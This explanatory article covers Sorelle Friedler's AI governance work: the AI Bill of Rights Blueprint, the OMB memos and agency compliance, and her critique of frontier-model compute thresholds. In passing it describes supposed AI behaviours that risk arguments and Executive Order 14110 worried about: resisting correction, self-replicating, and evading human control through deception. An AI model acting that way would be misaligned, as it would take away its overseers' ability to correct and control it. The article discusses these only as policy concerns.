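# Sorelle Friedler on AI governance: civil rights and present harms versus frontier and existential risk

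## Who Sorelle Friedler is and the debate she entered

Sorelle Friedler is a professor of computer science at Haverford College in Pennsylvania. She co-authored the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights ("the Blueprint"), an October 2022 White House paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems. She researches algorithmic fairness, the study of how software that ranks, scores or selects people can treat some groups worse than others. She argues that AI rules should start from harms people have already suffered, such as those caused by biased hiring programs or faulty benefits systems. Other researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, want governments to give at least as much weight to the danger that much more capable future systems could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. The two groups tend to want different laws, and legislators have heard from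 both since 2023.

### Career

Friedler earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland and worked as a software engineer at Google before she began researching AI's effects on people. She is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, which counts her work on disparate impact in machine learning among her key papers.

The term "disparate impact" comes from American discrimination law. An employer can break the law without meaning to discriminate if a rule that looks neutral shuts out one group far more often than another and the employer cannot justify it. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rough test for investigators to use in hiring cases, the four-fifths rule. Suppose a company hires 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. The second rate divided by the first is 0.6, which is below 0.8, so investigators would treat the gap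 as evidence of disparate impact.

Machine learning can easily create this kind of gap by accident. A program trained on a company's past hiring can reproduce the gap without data on applicants' race, because a home address or the wording of a résumé can stand in for it. Deleting the race column therefore fixes little, so researchers compare results across groups instead. The legal test is based on outcomes, regardless of intent or method, and Friedler's later policy proposals work in much the same way.

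She also helped found the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for this research. The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a large professional society for computer scientists. The program for one FAccT meeting lists her among the leaders of a session on how researchers could take part in policy debates. An undated Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Sorelle Friedler*, lists her as chair of the ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee. The ACM lists Larry Medsker as chair from 2023 to 2025, so her term cannot have begun before 2025.

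### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Under President Biden, Friedler worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as assistant director for data and democracy. On October 4, 2022, she announced the Blueprint with Alondra Nelson, who led the office's work on science and society, and Ami Fields-Meyer, Nelson's chief of staff. The three wrote that the office had spent a year on it and had heard from hundreds of people, including high school students and chief executives. They had in mind older Americans who had lost health benefits because an algorithm changed, fathers whom police had arrested based on facial recognition, and Black patients who had missed out on kidney transplants because a program treated them as less likely to have kidney disease.

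The 73-page paper sets out five protections. Systems should be safe and effective, or as Friedler puts it, they should work. Algorithms should not discriminate. People should have privacy protections built into the systems that handle their data, and some say in how others use that data. They should know when an automated system is involved in a decision about them and how it contributed to the result. They should also be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can correct mistakes.

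Much of the length comes from what OSTP called the technical companion. For each protection, it gives examples of past failures, a list of what designers and buyers should expect of a system, and cases where a law or company practice already meets that expectation. Under discrimination, for instance, the failure is a hiring tool that learns the characteristics of a firm's current employees and repeats the firm's past hiring pattern. The expected safeguard is to test for differences between demographic groups and reduce any found. The existing practice is an industry coalition's scorecard for hiring software.

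OSTP decided which systems the Blueprint would cover by asking what a system could do to people. The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, including privacy, schooling, housing, jobs, health care and government benefits. It would cover a simple formula that sets a disabled person's hours of home care, but probably not a sophisticated neural network that recommends songs. Friedler explained the choice at a public event on December 5, 2022, transcribed in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). She said that technical choices "can and do change with the speed of technological innovation." Her OSTP colleague Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had made a similar point in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking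 the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He preferred the phrase "automated systems" because what counted as AI in October 2022 might be different by November.

None of this was binding, because the Blueprint was not legislation, as Jerome Greco, a Legal Aid Society attorney on the Brookings panel, pointed out. Greco and Harlan Yu, who directed the justice and technology group Upturn, both objected to a disclaimer that seemed to exempt law enforcement and national security, where Greco thought much of the harm was being done. The administration was leaving detailed rules to the individual agencies, which know their own fields, but Alex Engler of Brookings worried that an agency with no interest in the subject would produce nothing. Engler had so far seen very little on insurance and almost nothing on policing.

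Friedler did not claim that the five principles were new. She told the audience that the purpose was to put the weight of the White House behind them and help move the discussion from principles into practice. She borrowed her reasoning from product safety. "You want to put protections in place before harm occurs," she said, rather than wait for somebody to sue. Testing and monitoring were already standard in software engineering, and she wanted companies to add checks for disparities between groups and a way for people to get help when a decision about them looks wrong.

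Greco's own cases show why a lawsuit is a poor substitute. Police run a photo through facial recognition software, and detectives show the matched person's picture to a witness, who picks it. At trial, prosecutors offer only the witness's identification as evidence, not the software's match, so the defense gets no hearing on whether the match was reliable.

### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

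OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, five days before Friedler's talk. Nobody at the event mentioned it. The closest reference came from an audience member who wanted to hear from affected communities instead of computer scientists "telling us about GPT three and GPT four."

Within months such models dominated the debate. At a California hearing in February 2024, Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that developers used to build a machine-learning model for one specific task but could now build one model and put many applications on top of it (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). This makes rules that depend on use, like the Blueprint's, awkward to apply, because the company that trains a model may not know what its customers will do with it. But regulators could also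 target the model itself. People began to talk about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and about rules that would apply to a model because of its size or abilities, regardless of how it was used.

Part of the case for those rules rested on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss on a comparable scale, such as humanity losing control of its own future. In outline, the argument is that companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at most mental work, but engineers have no dependable way to give such a system exactly the goals they intend. Unlike a biased hiring program, a very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction and leave nobody able to fix the mistake.

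In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Critics of large language models, writing in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the harms were already here and came from the people and companies deploying the technology. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. (DAIR is the research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, and *Stochastic Parrots* is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.)

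Then, in May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's brevity made it easy to sign, and signing did not commit anyone to a probability, a date or a particular law.

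The FAccT conference, which Friedler had helped found, responded a few weeks later. Its executive committee, which she had left by then, wrote a statement with the backing of more than 250 others. They argued that years of research had already shown how AI systems do damage and how to audit, redesign or resist them, and they urged policymakers to use existing tools. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Nelson and Venkatasubramanian had both signed. Nelson also joined the civil society groups in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, who objected to treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on AI risk. They warned that doing so would concentrate power further and lead to rules that did not fit the problem. These are the views of Friedler's colleagues and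 not necessarily her own.

People can care about both the present and future harms of AI. A researcher can worry about extinction and still accept that biased software hurts people, and Friedler's own product-safety argument calls for precautions before the damage occurs. The harder disagreement is about evidence. Fairness researchers can point to a person, a decision and the program that got it wrong. Extinction has no documented cases, so those who fear it have to argue from trends in what AI can do and from warning signs in experiments. Their critics doubt that this is enough to base a law on. The two sides also compete for legislators' attention, since a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings.

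The debate was still going in September 2026. That month, The Daily Pennsylvanian's *No — AI will not wipe out humanity by 2030, Penn experts say* (2026) contrasted an Anthropic employee's estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade with the views of academics who rejected the prospect.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden tried to address both concerns in one document. He signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023 (Brookings, *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*). The order led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to draft safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI, and it imposed reporting duties on companies developing the most powerful models. The R Street Institute, in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, complained that worst-case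 scenarios out of science fiction were driving the whole debate, and noted that the order came two days before a British summit on frontier AI. Friedler was more welcoming. In *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023), she, Janet Haven and Brian J. Chen called the order and the memo an important step and added that Congress still had to put the protections into law. Haven and Chen were at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. Congress did not pass the protections, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

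### What Friedler asked of California

Friedler presented her case to the California State Assembly's privacy committee in early 2024. Her slides are undated, but the agenda in the Assembly's *Understanding AI* (2024) lists her on the third panel of the committee's February 27 hearing, where Nonnecke also spoke.

In *AI and Policy Considerations*, Friedler began her recommendations with red lines, uses of AI that a state might forbid outright. Her example was police use of affective computing, software meant to read people's emotions. She told the committee that a yes-or-no decision about a use can be easier to make than a complex regulation. For most other uses, her advice was "Focus on impacts, not technical details." In her view, it didn't matter whether a company had used a neural network or how many layers the network had.

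Her list of impacts went well beyond discrimination. It included workers who lose their jobs, workers who label data, and the energy and water that large systems consume. She also said that farming software might encourage farmers to over-fertilize their land if it is not properly tested.

Friedler proposed a ban on algorithmic discrimination, mandatory impact assessments and a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to test that a system is safe and effective before anyone uses it. She said privacy law could cover what AI infers about people, with destruction of the model as a possible remedy. People would get notice, an explanation and a human to appeal to. She suggested enforcing these protections through regulation and a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for an official to act. She offered OMB's draft rules for federal agencies as one example legislators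 could copy.

Her answers to questions also covered general-purpose models. Companies sometimes say they cannot know what problems a generative system will cause, and she told the committee that this was "just not true." A developer could, for example, test a chatbot for medical misinformation before releasing it. So the duty of care she had in mind would apply to the makers of large models because of specific harms, not because of a model's size. According to CalMatters' transcript, she responded to the worry that rules would stifle innovation by saying that too many companies were busy making AI bigger, and that reasonable guardrails might push them toward making it better.

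Orly Lobel, a law professor on the same panel, had just described a "terminator effect," in which people fear AI that does not exist and neglect the AI that does. Friedler spoke next and did not mention existential risk in her testimony or on her slides. It had not come up in her 2022 Brookings talk either. She has said very little about it directly. Her main published remarks on it are in the essay she wrote with Haven and Chen, and they represent all three writers. Beyond that, her position on frontier regulation has to be inferred from the policies she supports.

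## Rules triggered by effects on people

Friedler's ideas have come closest to binding law in two memos on how the federal government uses AI. OMB, which carries out the president's policies inside the government, issued the first in March 2024 under Biden and replaced it in April 2025 under Trump. Friedler and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, recount the history of both memos and defend them in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). Friedler contributed to the Biden memo as well as the Blueprint, so she is partly defending her own work.

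The two authors trace the Biden memo to the Blueprint by comparing the texts. For example, the Blueprint's advice to test whether a system will work in its "real-world context" became an order to agencies in the memo. Congress had asked OMB for such guidance in 2020 and again in 2022, so the government still needed a memo after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### How the memos work

Both memos define AI broadly. They cover software that learns from data, and no system is "too simple" to count, however few parameters it has. But the definition in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the Trump memo, excludes programs that only follow rules a person wrote. It therefore excludes a hand-written formula for allocating hours of home care, which the Blueprint would cover.

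Next, the agency considers how the system affects people. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden memo, has two categories. Rights-impacting AI significantly affects someone's civil rights, privacy, opportunities or access to essential services. Safety-impacting AI significantly affects human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, among other things. The Trump memo merges the two into "high-impact AI." The system's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action, but a use can qualify even if a human has the final say.

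OMB also lists uses it presumes are covered. The Trump list has 15 categories, including patient diagnosis, facial recognition by police, fraud detection in benefits programs and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition can exempt it, but has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Every agency must appoint such an officer.

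For a covered use, the agency must follow OMB's minimum practices. Before launch, it tests the system and writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the agency's current process and examines the data and the possible harm to people's civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency monitors the results and trains the staff who use the system. It also offers people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

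The memo exempts small, short trials, and a chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or block critical work. The memo also does not cover national security systems, much as Greco and Yu had feared when they objected to the Blueprint's disclaimer.

### A small model with serious effects

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs score to sort its patients by health risk. Friedler and Selbst cite it to explain why a minimum size would be a mistake. The score comes from logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI, and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The model multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight learned from past records, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For example, if a recent hospital stay adds 1.5 to a patient's total of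 −1, the probability rises from 27 percent to 62 percent.

A rule for models trained with a huge amount of computing would not apply to this model. Yet if its weights are wrong, a sick veteran could look healthy and miss out on care. That might happen if the model learned from the records of people who had trouble getting appointments, and so treated a short medical record as a sign of good health.

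Under the memos, the score counts as AI because the model learns from data, and patient risk assessment is on the list of uses presumed to be covered. The VA would have to test the score before using it, keep checking it as the patients change, and withdraw it if the safeguards were not in place. The phrase "principal basis" is the weak point, because a nurse sees the patient as well as the score, and the VA could argue that the nurse's judgment determined the decision.

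The example is a good argument against using model size as the only trigger. It doesn't settle whether very large models need additional rules.

### Who decides which harms matter

OMB decided for the agencies which harms to worry about, and Friedler and Selbst credit the Blueprint's focus on civil rights for that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, left that decision to each organization in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. NIST encourages organizations to identify the risks they care about, and it does not tell them how much risk is too much. Friedler and Selbst point out that an organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework and do almost nothing.

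Agencies still have plenty of discretion over how to comply. They reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide. A principle such as "systems should be safe" gives the staff responsible for these uses very little guidance, and OMB could not write separate rules for each. Friedler and Selbst call the memos "intermediate instruments," documents that turn broad principles into tasks an agency can carry out and OMB can check, but that are general enough to cover very different uses.

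Canadian officials use a questionnaire for the same purpose. It produces a risk score, and a higher score brings more requirements and approval by a more senior person. Precautions can lower the score, so a department can offset one kind of risk against another. OMB does not allow this, although it qualifies several practices with "where appropriate." Friedler and Selbst do not say which approach is better. They think states and large companies also need a similar instrument, and Maryland law already requires one for the state's own AI.

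### What the Trump memo kept and dropped

Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much of the memo survived, given how quickly Trump revoked Biden's order. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories, most of the minimum practices and the duty to stop. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached a similar conclusion.

OMB mainly cut individual rights and protections against discrimination. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or let them opt out. People can still appeal, but that is less useful to someone who never learns that AI was involved. OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias", and took election systems and a range of school uses, such as software that detects cheating, off the presumed list.

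The Biden memo required agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity. The Trump memo has them look for possible violations of civil rights law and make "appropriate mitigations." Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the cuts may be simple editing, since the new memo is about a third shorter, but they think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination.

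A separate Trump order makes the change matter more because it rejects disparate impact as a legal theory. If the government recognizes only intentional discrimination as illegal, an agency has little reason to look for accidental gaps between groups.

### What the agencies did

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply with the Biden memo. The law firm Mintz (2024) explained that agencies could adopt the practices, stop using the system, or seek a waiver or a one-year extension.

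The VA reported 229 AI uses, 145 of them rights- or safety-impacting, and nearly all of those 145 had extensions. Friedler and Selbst found its completed evaluations thoughtful. The VA warned that clinicians might rely too much on the model that estimates suicide risk, and that bias in the model could lead to unfair distribution of care. It also disclosed that the model's performance was getting worse over time.

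The Justice Department reported 240 uses of AI, 140 of them rights- or safety-impacting, and took no extensions, which gave it the better record by that measure alone. But for every implemented use it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None." These uses included ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts police, even though research the department had funded raised problems with it.

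Friedler and Selbst accept that deferring to agencies brings uneven compliance. They concede that the Biden memo may have left more oversight to later administrations than its writers intended. A day after the memo came out, Janet Haven, Friedler's co-author on the 2023 essay, worried in *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed* (2024) that the chief AI officers' discretion was perhaps the memo's weakest part.

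OMB can see whether an agency has filled in a form, but it has few people who could tell whether "None" is a credible answer. The public cannot easily challenge such an answer either, because the Trump memo creates no rights for people outside the government, such as the private right of action that Friedler proposed to California.

The 2025 inventories came out in January 2026. The table compares the 2024 figures with 2025 counts from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. "Flagged" means rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and high-impact in 2025.

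| | Uses in 2024 | Flagged in 2024 | Uses in 2025 | Flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 (63%) | 367 | 215 (59%) |
| Justice | 240 | 140 (58%) | 314 | 114 (36%) |
| All reporting agencies | about 2,100 | 351 (16.5%) | 3,611 | 445 (12.3%) |

The Department of Health and Human Services listed 447 uses and flagged two. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 85 percent of those flagged in 2024 kept the label. The other 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

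In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler objected to the phrase "principal basis." She said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because high-impact systems usually inform a human who then decides. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The Biden memo's definition used the same phrase, so her objection applies to it too. However, Brookings notes that agencies in 2024 had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Friedler was also "a little disappointed" that the VA had stopped publishing its detailed accounts of risk.

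More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact uses. But a blank field does not prove that an agency did nothing, and the 445 include systems that agencies had not yet launched. The inventories came out before April 3, 2026, the deadline for agencies to comply with the Trump memo or stop using the systems.

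The deadline had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the VA had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed systems and withdrawn four others from use. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Other agencies changed their classifications. The Energy Department, for example, reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact. Justice and Homeland Security posted no update. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment in January. By August, the bureau's AI chief counted 139 approved uses of all kinds, up from 50 in its January inventory, according to FedScoop (2026).

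Homeland Security published its update in July. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), outside analysts credited the department with filling in most of the missing safeguards but found the revisions uneven. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool that checks travelers' identities, gave no reason, and erased what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate reader back to "pilot," a status that can exempt a system from the minimum practices. It also retired its "Hurricane Score," which had rated immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. A Brookings researcher guessed that the score had not helped much, so its retirement may be unrelated to the memo.

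Disputes over classification continued into the fall. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the government's personnel office had advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, although OMB's list includes decisions on loans. The agency's inspector general told it to classify its systems better, Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

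The duty to stop has taken some systems out of use, but an agency that wants to keep one can often do so by reclassifying it. A clearer test, such as the one Friedler suggested to FedScoop, would remove the easiest way to avoid the duty, but it would not help when an agency concludes that a gunshot detector poses no risks.

### Do impact assessments burden ordinary users?

The policy writer Dean Ball objects to impact assessments on different grounds. In Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written after the November 2024 election, he criticized state laws that would require private businesses to conduct them. The OMB memos use much the same tool, though he was not writing about them.

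Ball allows that assessments can make sense for a bank that trains a small model on its own loan records. The records may reflect past discrimination, and adopting the model is a big project anyway, so some extra paperwork does little harm. He then imagines a dentist who asks a chatbot to help with invoices. Within a minute, it has automated the office's paperwork and, unprompted, built a model that predicts each patient's future dental needs and suggests new prices. Because this could affect what some groups of patients pay, the dentist has to write an impact assessment describing how the practice will use the AI. But the dentist can't know that without first trying the AI, which isn't allowed until the assessment is done. Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralizing every decision about AI and forbidding employees to experiment.

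A presumptive list partly addresses this. Under a list like OMB's, the dentist could automate invoices without writing an assessment, because invoicing would not be on it. Predicting patients' needs probably would be on it, as a form of patient risk assessment, and that is the part of Ball's story where a patient could get hurt. OMB's exemption for small trials would also let the dentist experiment first. But listed uses can still require judgment, and a dentist has no chief AI officer to consult. Federal agencies have whole offices to make these judgments, and they still reported 110 uses in 2025 that were on the presumed list but that they considered not high-impact. The trouble over Copilot at the Energy Department suggests that general-purpose tools are especially awkward to classify.

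Ball would exempt general-purpose models entirely and limit the laws to intentional discrimination. The exemption would free a landlord who screened tenants with a chatbot from duties that applied to a landlord using a simple statistical model, even if both turned away the same people. Limiting the laws to intentional discrimination would leave out the accidental discrimination that Friedler most wants to catch. Ball's complaint about cost is strongest for small businesses with harmless uses. A short, specific list with room for trials would meet much of that complaint, but no list can settle the disagreement over disparate impact.

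### A ban in schools

Friedler sometimes thinks safeguards are not enough. In *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (2025), Friedler and Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, called on schools to stop students using generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding projects. The ban would last until researchers know how the tools affect learning and schools can protect children's well-being and privacy. The only exception would be classes about AI itself, where students might build or criticize such systems.

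Their main argument is that students learn by doing the work, and that getting a correct answer from a chatbot skips that work. Friedler saw this in a course for third-year computer science students, where some who had relied on AI in their introductory classes stared at blank screens, unable to start. Teachers call this the "junior-year wall." Coding tools could not do the harder assignments then, but they have improved a great deal since, so students may now get past the wall without having learned any more. The two authors also reject the idea that fairness means giving poorer children more access to AI, pointing out that upper-class schools in Silicon Valley restricted phones long before most others did.

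One teacher's experience is weak evidence for a ban from elementary school to college, and the authors acknowledge that they do not know whether all generative AI harms learning. Broader research has given them some support. Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) described a Brookings study that found the risks currently overshadow the benefits. The study drew on interviews and focus groups in 50 countries and a review of hundreds of research articles. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Klein's *Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) attributed both decisions to parents' concerns and quoted a Stanford education professor who doubted that schools could switch the technology off.

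CoSN, an association for school technology leaders, argued in *From Risk to Readiness* that students will simply use AI on their own devices, without a teacher's guidance. The Brookings commentary *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026) took a middle position, favoring a slowdown that allows vetted tools.

The schools article goes further than Friedler's earlier product-safety argument. She and Turner Lee think education is too important to put at risk while the research is incomplete, and they would make the technology's supporters wait for the evidence. People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI reason similarly, but a school district can lift a mistaken ban the next year, and teachers can already see the harm in their classrooms.

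## Friedler's objections to frontier-model rules and existential-risk arguments

Friedler's most explicit remarks on existential risk are two short passages in the Brookings commentary she published with Janet Haven and Brian J. Chen on November 16, 2023, about two and a half weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. They noted with approval that the accountability measures in the order and OMB's draft memo "focus on current harms and not existential risk." They thought this made the two documents useful to policymakers who deal with their constituents' everyday concerns. Later in the commentary, they listed fears about generative AI, ranging from the replacement of skilled writers to "the overblown notion that it will end humanity as we know it."

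That notion had been in the news for months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the open letter of March 2023 on whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us."

The three writers asserted that the fear was overblown but gave no argument for this. They did not estimate the danger or answer the scientists who had signed the extinction statement. They objected at greater length to the order's rules for large models, and most of those objections do not depend on whether AI could end humanity.

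### What the order required of large models

A president cannot make new law by executive order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. This Korean War statute lets a president direct private industry for national defense, and the government used it during the COVID pandemic to get masks and ventilators made. Biden used it to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model."

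*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order published in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

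Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers, and who held the finished models. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce bad outcomes. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence events, and self-replication by the model.

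The order required companies to hand over test results and, before NIST's guidance existed, only the results of tests they had chosen to run. Friedler and her co-authors described this as a requirement to test models in advance, which is stronger than the order's wording. The reporting rules did not let the government block a release.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used a compute threshold as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations, though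 real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

### Did the order leave out existential risk?

The remark about "current harms and not existential risk" fairly describes OMB's draft memo and the order's sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, but not the rules for large models. Self-replication and escape from human control are central worries for people who fear that AI could cause extinction, and neither was a documented harm in 2023. Biological weapons are less clear-cut, since an attack could kill many people without threatening the species. But here too the order was preparing for something that had not happened. It told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help someone make such weapons and commissioned a study of the question from the National Academies.

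One day earlier, Chen (2023) had given a more accurate account in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, writing that the order joined remedies for harms in housing, work and education to technical protocols for frontier models. He disliked the combination, arguing that a politics of "safety" tends to produce standards, audits and reporting requirements but leaves alone the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that make AI profitable. He compared it with the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence," which the political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues ended up modernizing the police bureaucracy and limiting more basic change.

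Chen wrote that alone, and it is somewhat at odds with the piece he published with Friedler and Haven the next day. In it, the three counted company reporting as "hard accountability," unlike voluntary standards and company promises. They called advance testing against set standards, with a duty to report the results, "potentially useful." They also regretted that the order did not require the companies building some of the biggest systems to report their energy and water use. So they were willing to put special duties on large developers, but they objected to what those duties covered and to the order's criteria for choosing models.

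### Which harms companies had to report

Friedler, Haven and Chen pointed out that the reporting rules covered only national defense and critical infrastructure, including cybersecurity and bioweapons, because the rules rested on the Defense Production Act. Public concern about generative AI was much broader. A company could have met every requirement without revealing that its chatbot invented drug doses or repeated racial stereotypes. The order's general definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs," but the test results that companies had to report did not include discrimination.

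One reply is that Biden had no better law to use. A defense statute is a poor basis for rules on medical advice or hiring, and the order addressed discrimination separately, through the agencies that enforce civil rights law. Friedler and her co-authors acknowledged these limits and asked Congress to legislate. Their objection is a good reason to require more kinds of testing, but not to drop the tests for bioweapons.

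### OpenAI's part in the definitions

The three writers also objected that the criteria for deciding which models were covered "appear to have been copied wholesale" from a policy document by OpenAI and other authors. The document was probably *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several universities and Brookings itself.

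The order closely resembles the paper, and someone in the White House had very likely read it. Three of the four examples of dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues gave reappear in the order, including "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation," which is repeated almost word for word. The figure of 10^26 is also in both. But "wholesale" is an exaggeration, because the order dropped the fourth example, personalized disinformation, and added nuclear and radiological weapons and a minimum number of parameters.

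Companies that help define which models the government will monitor have a stake in the definition. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules based on industry expertise could end up favoring industry. They also thought that no existing general-purpose model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so their proposals targeted the next generation and would have spared products already on the market. But the companies most likely to build that next generation had employees who helped write the paper. OpenAI's involvement is a good reason to check the definition carefully, but it does not show that the definition is wrong.

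Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made a similar complaint in September 2024, when he alleged that RAND, a research organization, had played an outsized role in drafting this part of the order. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies, and cited Chen's essay in a footnote. A RAND spokesperson had said that it gave only initial recommendations for some provisions.

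### The dispute over compute thresholds

Friedler, Haven and Chen wrote that the size thresholds had "little substantive justification." They expected that new technology could cause the rules to miss the systems with the most potential for harm.

Anderljung and colleagues had given some reasons in their appendices for treating computing power as a rough sign of possible danger. As developers use more of it in training, models get better fairly predictably at the training task, such as predicting the next word. They also tend to gain a broader range of abilities, although it is hard to forecast when a particular one will appear. Computing power is also a practical measure because a company knows the approximate figure before training starts. And a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, which the paper estimated would cost around $100 million or more for computing alone, can also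 afford to comply.

None of this shows that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at a tenth of that. Anderljung and colleagues offered the number as an example and said they had no definite recommendation. Friedler and her co-authors were right that nobody had justified that figure.

They were also right that technical progress would weaken a fixed threshold, as the paper had conceded. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using one-eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to report. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as methods improve. Biden's order instead told the Commerce Department to set its own conditions and update them regularly, so 10^26 was only a starting point. Even with a formula,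 a developer could release a model from just under the threshold for anyone to download, and somebody else could then train it further.

Defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that they measure risk well. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute is the most suitable metric currently available for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They would use it to decide which companies must notify the government and evaluate their models, and then choose safeguards based on the evaluation results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends compute only as an initial filter, describing it as an even less direct guide to risk than a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide.

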